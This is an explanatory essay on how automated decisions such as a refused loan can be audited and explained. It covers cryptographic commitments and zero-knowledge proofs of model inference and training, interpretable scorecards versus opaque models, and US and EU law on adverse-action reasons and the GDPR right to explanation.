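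Temel simulated 500 decisions in a warehouse and reports that 98.1% of the records included the action, the alternatives and the reasons. Temel also counts 23 incomplete records, which would make the figure 95.4%. Neither number is good evidence about real robots, because Temel chose how often the simulated logging would fail. Temel's measure checks only that a record contains reasons, not that they are true. The comparison figures for LIME and SHAP are estimates, since Temel did not run either method.

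If the robot's software actually applies a rule about distance, its log can show why it stopped, but not why a neural network classified a shape as a person. Ojewale and colleagues accept a similar limit for their logs, which show the order of events but not that one caused another. A complete log could show that version 7 received debts of £90,000 and returned 0.30, and who had approved that version. To learn whether the applicant was refused the loan because of the extra zero, her expert would have to change the debts to £9,000 and run version 7 again.

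## Can it be proved that the stated model was the one applied?

The applicant's expert can rerun version 7 only if the lender hands it over, and the lender may treat the model as a trade secret. Even publishing the model would not prove that the lender used it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) points out that however much an organisation discloses about a rule, people can still wonder whether it applied that rule to them. Someone picked for a tax audit, for example, might suspect that an official singled them out on a whim. Voting machines show that the worry is reasonable. American authorities certify the software before an election, but in many cases officials have then run updated versions that nobody had certified.

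Kroll and colleagues want organisations to be able to prove procedural regularity, meaning that they announced a set of rules and applied it consistently in every case. In a 2016 draft of the article, Kroll and colleagues break this down into four conditions:

- The same rule decided every case.
- The organisation fixed and recorded the whole rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
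- No interested party controlled any random choices that went into the decision.

The second condition stops an organisation from writing a rule to target a particular person. For example, a tax authority could single someone out without naming them by giving extra weight to a certain combination of postcode, sex and birth month.

None of the conditions requires the public to see the rule. A tax office that published the signs it uses to detect fraud would help people avoid showing them, and a lender may have legitimate reasons to keep its rule secret. The difficulty is proving that the stated rule was the one applied while keeping it hidden.

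### Sealing the rule and the file

Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope. A hash that the lender files with a regulator works this way for long documents, but it can fail to hide short ones. For example, if the lender publishes the hash of the applicant's score, and scores run from 0 to 1 with two decimal places, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches.

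The lender can prevent this by hashing the score together with a long random number, which the neighbour would also have to guess. To open the commitment, the lender reveals both, and anyone can recalculate the hash. The lender has no practical way to find a different score and number that give the same hash, so it cannot later claim that the score was 0.50.

For the loan, the design that Kroll and colleagues propose would work as follows:

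1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes commitment A to its rule, which consists of version 7 of the model and the threshold of 0.45.
2. When the woman applies, it publishes commitment B to her file.
3. It makes the decision and publishes commitment C to the result.
4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying the rule in A to the file in B gives the result in C.

Without the last step, the lender could put meaningless data in A or refuse to open it. A court could punish the refusal and assume the worst, but it still would not know what the rule had been. The proof shows, at the time of the decision, that the three commitments are consistent with each other. The applicant can also check that A is the same for everyone, since a lender could otherwise commit to several rules and pick the one that suited it.

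The lender can open B for her and keep A sealed. If B lists her debts as £90,000, she will see the clerk's extra zero immediately. The proof will still be valid if B stays sealed, but she won't see the mistake.

### How a proof can reveal nothing else

Suppose a seller wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that two pens have different colours, without telling him which is red. The inspector puts the pens behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The seller can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers the inspector has good reason to believe her, but he still doesn't know which pen is red.

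Proofs about software also use random challenges that a cheat cannot prepare for. Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and a random challenge can check a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the lender claims that multiplying the first table by the second gives the third:

| First table | Second table | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 4, 6 |
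| 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 10, 13 |

The last number should be 12. An auditor picks two random numbers, such as 2 and 5, and multiplies the second table by them, which gives 2×2 + 0×5 = 4 and 1×2 + 3×5 = 17. Multiplying the first table by 4 and 17 gives 38 and 80. The correct product multiplied by 2 and 5 would also give 38 and 80, but the lender's gives 38 and 85. For two tables with 4,096 rows and columns, recomputing the product the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. Zero-knowledge systems apply more elaborate checks of this kind to committed numbers, so the auditor never sees the numbers.

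A proof can also cover what the rule would have done in another case. Kroll and colleagues give the example of proving that a credit score would have been the same if the person's gender had been different. An auditor testing a model from outside cannot tell whether the owner is answering with the model it really uses. Requiring every answer to come with a proof tied to commitment A would solve this problem, because answers from a substitute model would fail verification. Without seeing the model, the applicant's expert could ask what she would have scored with debts of £9,000 and get an answer that the lender could not fake.

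### A lottery that nobody can fix

The US State Department runs an annual lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas, meant for people from countries that send few immigrants. It puts the applicants from each region in random order and takes a certain number from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the lottery favours certain people. This suspicion can endanger winners, because others may treat a win as evidence that the winner secretly worked for the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led to incorrect results.

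Publishing the software would not remove the suspicion. The program gets its random numbers from the operating system, so every run gives a different order, and a corrupt official could rerun it until a favourite won. Publishing the applications would violate the applicants' privacy.

Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random choices from one recorded seed, so that a rerun gives the same order. But whoever picks the seed can determine who wins, so no one party should control it. Suppose the department, a charity and a group of applicants each choose a digit, add the three digits and keep the last digit of the total. If they choose 7, 4 and 5, the total is 16 and the seed is 6. As long as one of them chooses at random and independently of the others, all ten seeds are equally likely, whatever the others choose.

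But if the applicants see the 7 and the 4 before choosing, they can pick the digit that gives the seed they want. All three parties should therefore commit to their digits before anyone opens a commitment. A party who dislikes the total could still refuse to open, so the organisers also need a rule for refusals.

With a much longer seed, the visa lottery could run like this:

1. Before applications open, the department publishes a commitment to its software and a random number of its own.
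2. After the deadline, it publishes a commitment to all the applications.
3. At a public ceremony, officials draw a second random number, as state lotteries do.
4. The software combines both numbers with the details of each application to calculate that person's place in the order.
5. The department announces the results, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software and applications produced them.

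The department could still add invented applicants to the committed list and give any visas they won to its friends. An applicant who confirms that her own entry is on the list can't tell from this whether the others are real. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that closing it is technically difficult, though research on secure voting offers methods.

The visa lottery is also an unusually easy case because Congress wrote the rule, so an auditor who opens the commitment can compare the software with the statute. An auditor of a lender's model has no such public text to compare it with.

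### Proofs for language models

A company that charges for a large language model can save money by secretly running a smaller one. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, aim to address this risk with zero-knowledge proofs. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that producing a full cryptographic proof typically takes at least a thousand times as much work as the calculation itself, because every elementary step needs its own cryptographic operations.

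Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) built zkLLM, which can prove that the stated model was the one applied for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion, committing to the model took 531 seconds, which the owner has to do only once. Proving one run on a text of 2,048 tokens took another 620 seconds. The proof was 183 kB and took 2.36 seconds to check. When Anchuri and colleagues reran the software on a different processor, proving took 388.3 seconds. Both proving times are far too long for a chatbot, but a lender that takes a week to send a letter could wait ten minutes for a proof.

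These proofs work with whole numbers, so zkLLM proves what a rounded version of the model computes. Rounding hardly affected how well the model predicted text, raising its perplexity, a measure of error, from 7.036 to 7.049. For an applicant close to the threshold, however, the two versions might give different decisions, so the lender should use the rounded one to decide. The rounded version would also be easier to rerun exactly. Ordinary language models are hard to rerun because their sums can change with the order of addition, which doesn't happen with whole numbers.

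In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) proves each layer of the network separately, with proofs of about 3.5 KB each, and uses a chain of hashes to tie each layer's output to the next layer's input. The proofs for a 12-layer model would total about 83 KB, and several computers could work on them at once. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, where proving one layer took 94 seconds. The proving time of about 14 minutes for GPT-2 Small, whose layers are 768 wide, is a projection that assumes faster hardware. Sun and colleagues have shown more with zkLLM, which they ran on models many times larger.

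NanoZK hides the model from the auditor, but the company running the model can still read the user's text. A lender that sent applicants' files to an outside provider would therefore reveal their finances to that provider.

### Checking a random path instead

The method Anchuri and colleagues published in March 2026 avoids proving every step. The provider has already committed to the model's parameters, and when it runs the model, it also commits to every internal number the run produces. The auditor picks one output number at random and recalculates it from the numbers that feed into it, then does the same for one of those numbers, and so on back to the input. The provider has to open only the numbers along this path and those that feed into them.

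Checking isolated numbers would be simpler than checking a path from output to input. But two models' internal numbers often differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass even if a different model had been applied. A path from output to input always includes the later layers.

| | Full proof (zkLLM) | Random path |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
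| Size of the evidence | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Checking it | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |
| Does it hide the model? | Yes | No, it reveals some parameters |
| What it is designed to catch | Any wrong output, beyond a small rounding error | The use of a clearly different model |

The 5.8 milliseconds appears to be for a text of only 64 tokens. A longer text would take longer, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

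The speed depends on two assumptions. One is that models with clearly different outputs also have different internal numbers, in enough places for a random path to reveal a difference. The other is that someone who cheats runs another model and commits to the numbers that model produced. Anchuri and colleagues tested the first assumption on two image classifiers and, using only 25 texts, on two versions of Llama 2. The paths always showed a difference. They also tried to forge internal numbers that would fit the committed model, and none of about 3.5 million path checks on Llama 2 came close to passing.

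A more careful cheat could run the right model and alter a single number. If that number is one of 4,096 in a layer, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it, and the auditor would need about 12,270 independent paths for a 95% chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against every kind of cheating on language models as an open problem. They argue that weaker checks are enough when auditors can make many of them and the penalties are severe. This is persuasive for a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model, since repeated checks would eventually catch it, but much less reassuring to someone who suspects that a lender cheated once, in her case.

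### Proofs about training

A proof that version 7 scored the applicant doesn't show how the lender made version 7. A full proof of training would have to cover every training step to show that the parameters came from the stated data by the stated method. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds per step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 102 days. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* project reports about one minute per step for a network of similar size, which would reduce the total to about a week. Language models are at least a hundred times larger. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the smaller task of proving that someone adapted an existing language model as stated.

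zkLLMPoT proves how well a finished model does on a test, although Liang and colleagues call it a proof of training. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. The amount of computation the proof requires doesn't depend on how long the training took.

For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, committing took 138 to 206 seconds and proving took 41 to 59 seconds. The proofs were 17 to 20 MiB and took less than half a second to check. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving took 131 seconds. These times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, made on artificial data, so a complete proof of a real model might take longer.

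An auditor can choose what the test measures, such as the difference between a model's average error on two groups of people. A regulator could then learn the size of that gap without seeing the model. The proof would not show whether the developer had trained the model on data it had no right to use.

### Trusting the chip instead of the mathematics

Showing which model ran takes less computation with secure hardware. Some processors have a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The result is called an attestation. The applicant's expert can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with the one the lender published. The program can add hashes of the applicant's file and her score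 to the attestation.

The processor does the ordinary calculation with fairly little extra work, so the method suits large models and quick answers. Wang intends NanoZK for decisions that can wait minutes, such as medical and legal decisions, and leaves live conversation to secure hardware and related techniques.

The expert then has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly and protected its keys. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel processors. A lender with such a key could have signed a false statement about which model it had run. The lender is also well placed to attack the chip, because it is in the lender's own building. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trust in the computer's manufacturer, but it does depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve and on the proof software having no serious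 bugs.

### Proving that an explanation was computed as stated

The same techniques can prove where the explanation in the applicant's letter came from. With *ExpProof* (2025), the lender makes its LIME settings public and commits in advance to the model and a random number. When it decides her case, it publishes the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model.

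Repeating LIME's search for the best-fitting simple model inside the proof would take a lot of computation. The lender therefore supplies a second set of numbers that puts an upper bound on how much better any other answer could be. The proof only has to show that this bound is below a published maximum.

A lender using ExpProof could not explain its decisions with a fairer-looking substitute model, because the explanation has to come from the model that made the decision. It also could not keep rerunning LIME until chance produced a convenient result. But it could still choose convenient settings at the start, or commit to a model built to fool LIME. The applicant would know that the lender had calculated the explanation correctly, but not whether the explanation accurately reflected how the model made the decision.

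### Who judges the committed rule?

Suppose the lender's committed rule subtracts 0.2 from every woman's score. The lender fixed the rule in advance and applies it to everyone, so it meets the conditions for procedural regularity, and every proof is valid. Because the rule is secret, no applicant can see what is wrong with it. Kroll and colleagues state clearly that showing software matches its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy. A valid proof also does not explain why the model gave the applicant 0.30 or show whether her file was accurate.

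Someone with the right to open commitment A therefore has to examine the rule. Kroll and colleagues give this role to courts and oversight bodies, which could compel the lender to reveal the rule and check that it matches the published commitment. An examiner with this power often does not need a zero-knowledge proof, because she can rerun the model on the applicant's file.

The proof is more useful to people who will never have access to the model. A regulator could examine version 7 once, test it for discrimination and publish the commitment to the version it approved. Each applicant could then check that the lender had used the approved version on her file, without trusting the lender or seeing the model.

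## Does building an interpretable system remove the need for explanation after the fact?

A lender would not need a second program to explain its model if the applicant could follow the model's calculation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand.

Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. An explanation can also predict the model's output well while relying on different inputs. In American data on defendants, race correlates with age and criminal record. An explanation could therefore use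 race to imitate a model that uses only age and record, and a defendant might read, incorrectly, that the model had predicted his arrest because he is Black.

This argument is an objection to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about one case, such as "the applicant would have scored 0.47 with half the debts", can be completely accurate even though it can't replace the model. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for important decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person.

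### A score the applicant can work out herself

Suppose the lender used this invented scorecard and approved anyone with at least 45 points:

| Item | Points | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 50 | 50 |
| Debts larger than a year's income | −15 | −15 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | −10 | −10 |
| Missed payment in the past year | −20 | 0 |
| Same job for at least three years | +5 | +5 |
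| Total | | 30 |

The scorecard is both the calculation and the explanation. The applicant can see that a longer credit history would have given her 40 points, which is not enough, and that without the deduction for debts she would have had 45, which is. If she owes £9,000, which is less than she earns in a year, she can work out that she was refused the loan because the clerk added a zero to her debts. She doesn't need an expert to rerun the model, or a cryptographic proof that the lender applied the published card to her file.

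Staff can also see what a short scorecard leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. COMPAS also uses more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one mistake in a file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With the four entries on the lender's card, the chance would be about 4%.

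A computer can choose the items and the points. Rudin describes programs that search for the model f that minimises

(share of past cases f gets wrong) + λ · size(f)

where the size is the number of items or rules. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. One such program, CORELS, took less than a minute to find the best short list of rules for data on defendants in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

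A simple model is still a black box to outsiders if its owner keeps it secret. Lenders may worry that applicants will exploit a published scorecard, but Rudin replies that improving a well-designed credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That reply works when an applicant pays off her debts, but not when a tax office publishes its list of fraud signs.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

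Rudin argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate than black boxes, particularly for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models did just as well, and one of them won a prize. The winning entry was an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, as the scorecard does. The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that simple rules can match the best machine learning.

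Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated newer additive models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe those results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability. They also compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether someone will default, so a lender would have to try several.

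Recent opaque models have a much larger advantage. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark of 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the rankings of 99 methods as of October 2026. One column shows the average gap between each method's error and the best method's error on each dataset, as a percentage of the method's own error. For example, an error of 0.10 where the best method achieves 0.08 is a gap of 20%.

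| Method | Can people read it? | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | No | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 4.4% |
| XGBoost | No | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine (EBM) | Yes | 20.6% |
| Random forest | No | 22.7% |
| Linear model | Yes | 33.8% |

An EBM is an additive model that learns a curve for each input. It comes close to XGBoost and beats random forests, two opaque methods a lender might have used when Rudin was writing. LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables that can then make predictions on a new one without further training. Rudin's claim no longer holds on average against these models. The EBM figure is also for a blend of several versions, which is harder to interpret than just one. A single tuned version had a gap of 21.2%.

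The benchmark may not reflect lending well. Erickson and colleagues left out data that change over time, and a recession can change who repays. A fixed dataset also can't show the benefit Rudin considers most important in practice, which is that people who understand a model can find mistakes in its data. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

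Researchers have also tried to combine the two kinds of model. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) fit one linear rule to a whole dataset. For each new case, they then use a foundation model to find similar past cases and fit a correction to the rule. Over 386 evaluations, their method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model alone. Unlike a line fitted by LIME, the corrected rule makes the decision itself. The applicant could check the arithmetic, but not see why the system compared her with those particular borrowers.

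*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a similar approach, showing how much weight each past case had in a prediction. Its model was about 82.9% accurate on 55 datasets, compared with 83.3% for the best version of the opaque model it was based on. It too relies on a neural network to determine which cases are similar.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain important decisions when a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) would require the organisation to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. This would be very hard, since a lender that finds no such model may not have searched well enough. Rudin's weaker proposal, that organisations report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, seems more practical. A regulator could then decide whether the extra accuracy justified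 using a model whose calculations people can't check.

### Images and text

An image classifier takes pixels as input, and people could not interpret a scorecard that gave points to individual pixels. Rudin describes a neural network that instead compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. The network calculates its answer by adding up these similarities. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, so a person can see that it matched two throats without knowing whether it responded to their colour, their texture or something in the background.

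Rudin offers no comparable replacement for a system that reads letters and bank statements. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that the choice between a readable model and a black box no longer exists in many fields because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. For any set of past loans, there may be many models that make about the same number of mistakes. Researchers call them a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If f₀ is an acceptable model and ε is the extra error someone is willing to tolerate, the set contains every model f in the chosen family for which

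error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε

If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, the set contains simpler models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that simple models should do well when outcomes are partly random. Loan repayment is partly random because people lose jobs or fall ill in ways that no application form could predict.

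A lender will find many simple models if it tolerates a large loss of accuracy (a large ε), but may find none if it tolerates almost no loss. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the right tolerance depends on the application, so someone has to choose it and defend the choice.

Models with equal accuracy can also treat the same person differently. If two models are each wrong about 20% of applicants, they could disagree about as many as 40%, because they may be wrong about different people. Suppose a second scorecard predicts past repayments as well as the first but deducts only 5 points for large debts and 5 for a short credit history. The applicant would score 50 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 45 points and get the loan, even with the extra zero in her file. The lender can show her exactly how the first card led to a refusal, but it can't cite accuracy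 as a reason for using that card instead of the second.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes this objection in medicine. When several models are equally good, choosing one as "best" is effectively arbitrary, and a patient can hardly give meaningful consent to a decision that depends on that choice. Having several equally good models can also be useful. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) discusses the idea that companies should search among equally accurate models for one that discriminates less.

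Simple models make this problem easier to examine. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in a Rashomon set is generally infeasible, but *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) reports that researchers can do it for some simple families, including short scorecards. A lender could count how many of the equally accurate cards would have refused the applicant. If 98% would have, the choice of card hardly affected her, but if only half would have, the lender needs a better justification or a person to review her case.

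### When tested accuracy may matter more

The philosopher Alex John London defends the medical use of opaque models in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is uncertain. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so carefully testing a system's accuracy for a particular use can matter more than explaining how it works.

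This is persuasive if the tests resemble the conditions in which doctors will use the system. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which describes the equipment, not the patient. Such a network could do well in one hospital and badly in another with different machines.

London's argument is weaker for lending. A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fully test its model's accuracy. A patient and her doctor also usually want the same result, but a lender and an applicant may not, because a model accurate enough for the lender's profits may still refuse many people who would have repaid. Even a very accurate model would have received the wrong figure for this applicant's debts.

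### A language model translates and a solver decides

When a decision depends on written documents, a language model can extract the facts and leave the decision to a program with explicit rules. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests a system of this kind, called VERDICT, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. It works as follows:

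1. A language model turns the trial's written requirements into logical conditions, such as "cancer stage = IV".
2. It searches the patient's record for each condition. If the record is silent, it applies a stated policy for missing information or marks the condition as unresolved.
3. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true together, decides whether the patient is eligible. It gives her the benefit of the doubt on unresolved conditions and lists what it assumed.
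4. A related solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision.
5. A language model writes up the result for the clinician.

The researchers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the decision itself. They used the F1 score, which rewards a system for finding eligible patients without wrongly including others and has a maximum of 1. On 363 pairs of patients and trials, using GPT-5-mini, VERDICT scored 0.828 and the best of the other systems scored 0.776. On another 552 pairs, using GPT-4.1, the scores were 0.900 and 0.884. An explicit decision procedure therefore did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but the language models were old and the patient records were synthetic.

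VERDICT's larger advantage is that its stated reasons determine its decisions. The researchers edited the records of patients whom the other systems had rejected, removing the stated reasons for rejection. The systems changed their decisions in only 27% to 65% of the edited cases that passed a check by another language model. A clinician who reviewed a sample judged about 80% of the edits valid, so these rates are approximate. In VERDICT, changing the conditions that the solver identifies must reverse the decision, but this guarantee covers only the logical version of the case, not the original documents.

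A clinician also compared the written explanations without knowing which system had produced them. The clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one system, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against another, with two ties. One clinician's opinion of so few cases is weak evidence that doctors in general would find VERDICT's explanations more useful.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* proposes a different design for cases where the facts are uncertain. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how they depend on each other, would make the decision. In the paper's invented example, a language model reads a benefit claim and finds that the applicant is unemployed but may have a regular income. The network flags the conflict, so the language model rechecks the evidence about income. It finds no income, and the network calculates an 87% probability that the applicant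 is eligible. Nobody has tested this design, and the paper acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to convert a language model's confidence into the probabilities the network needs.

### What remains to be checked

A solver can apply its rules correctly to facts that a language model extracted wrongly. VERDICT disagreed with the official labels in 59 of the 363 cases, and the researchers traced the cause of each disagreement. In 10 cases, the language model had misread the text. In 31, the record lacked information, and VERDICT's policy filled the gap differently from the people who labelled the cases. Most of the remaining disagreements arose because the labels used a looser idea of eligibility. If a lender used such a system, the applicant would need to see the passage behind each extracted fact as well as the solver's reasoning.

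Someone also has to justify the rules. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a points system for predicting which prisoners would violate parole, and it counted being a "recent immigrant" against them. Anyone could read that rule, but that did not make it fair. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* warns that a badly designed network would produce orderly, consistent records of wrong decisions, which officials might trust more than an unexplained answer. It also warns against learning the rules from past decisions, because officials may have refused benefits to people who were legally entitled to them.

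Even a sound rule depends on what its data mean. The CORELS list predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. On the lender's card, "debts" might or might not include a student loan, or a mortgage the applicant shares with her former husband. If the lender counts the whole mortgage, she could lose 15 points even after the clerk removes the extra zero, and she couldn't learn why from the card.

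## Does the law require explanations or evidence?

A lender that uses an automated system to refuse a loan must usually tell the applicant why. Some laws also make companies keep records that a regulator can inspect, and a few require someone outside the company to test the system. As of December 2026, several of the most important record-keeping duties had not yet taken effect.

### American lenders must give specific reasons

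Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the main reasons and must be specific. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach its qualifying score. Lenders usually send up to four standard reasons, such as card balances too high compared with credit limits.

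The letter about the applicant's short credit history and high debts would probably comply with Regulation B, whose official commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender also does not have to tell her what figure it used, so she would not learn that the model had received debts of £90,000 instead of £9,000.

The commentary gives lenders some freedom in choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the threshold, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she did worst by comparison. Suppose its scorecard deducts 15 points for her debts and 10 for her short credit history, and the average deductions are as follows:

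| Comparison group | Average deduction for debts | Average deduction for credit history | How much more she lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 12 | 2 | 3 on debts, 8 on credit history |
| All applicants | 5 | 4 | 10 on debts, 6 on credit history |

Her main problem is her credit history when she is compared with people who only just passed, but her debts when she is compared with everyone. A letter with room for four reasons would include both, but if the lender's model had 30 inputs, the choice of comparison group might change which reasons the letter included. SHAP users also have to choose a comparison group.

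If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives her more rights. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and give her the credit score it used, with the key factors behind that score. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes in it. A dispute would help if the agency had listed someone else's debt under her name, but not if the lender's own clerk added the extra zero, because that error wouldn't appear in her credit report.

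### European law gives her an explanation and her data

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

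In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. This limits the lender's ability to argue that its decision was not solely automated because an employee made it after seeing the score.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation. The words "to obtain an explanation" appear only in Recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introductory text. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the right exists.

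That case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

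The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that the agency had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. She would then have had evidence as well as an explanation.

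The Court of Justice required less, holding that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a form the person can easily understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

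Because the Court requires a description of the procedure "actually" applied, a lender that sends a plausible but unfaithful explanation would seem to breach its standard. The judgment also requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the score it gave CK differed from the one behind the refusal, if the Vienna court confirms that they differed. But the Court did not give CK a general right to the list of other people's scores that the expert had recommended, so she might still have to rely on the agency's word.

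The GDPR would help the loan applicant more than American law in one respect, because Article 15 separately entitles her to a copy of the data the lender holds about her. She could then find the extra zero and have it corrected. The lender might also tell her that she would have got the loan if her debts had been £9,000, but she could not test that without access to version 7 of the model.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more. The Court held that a company claiming this protection must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A judge might therefore examine the lender's formula even if the applicant never sees it. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because a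 country cannot decide the balance between those interests in advance.

### Will the GDPR's rules change?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to EU digital law, including a new version of Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That could affect an applicant who wants her file so she can challenge a rejection.

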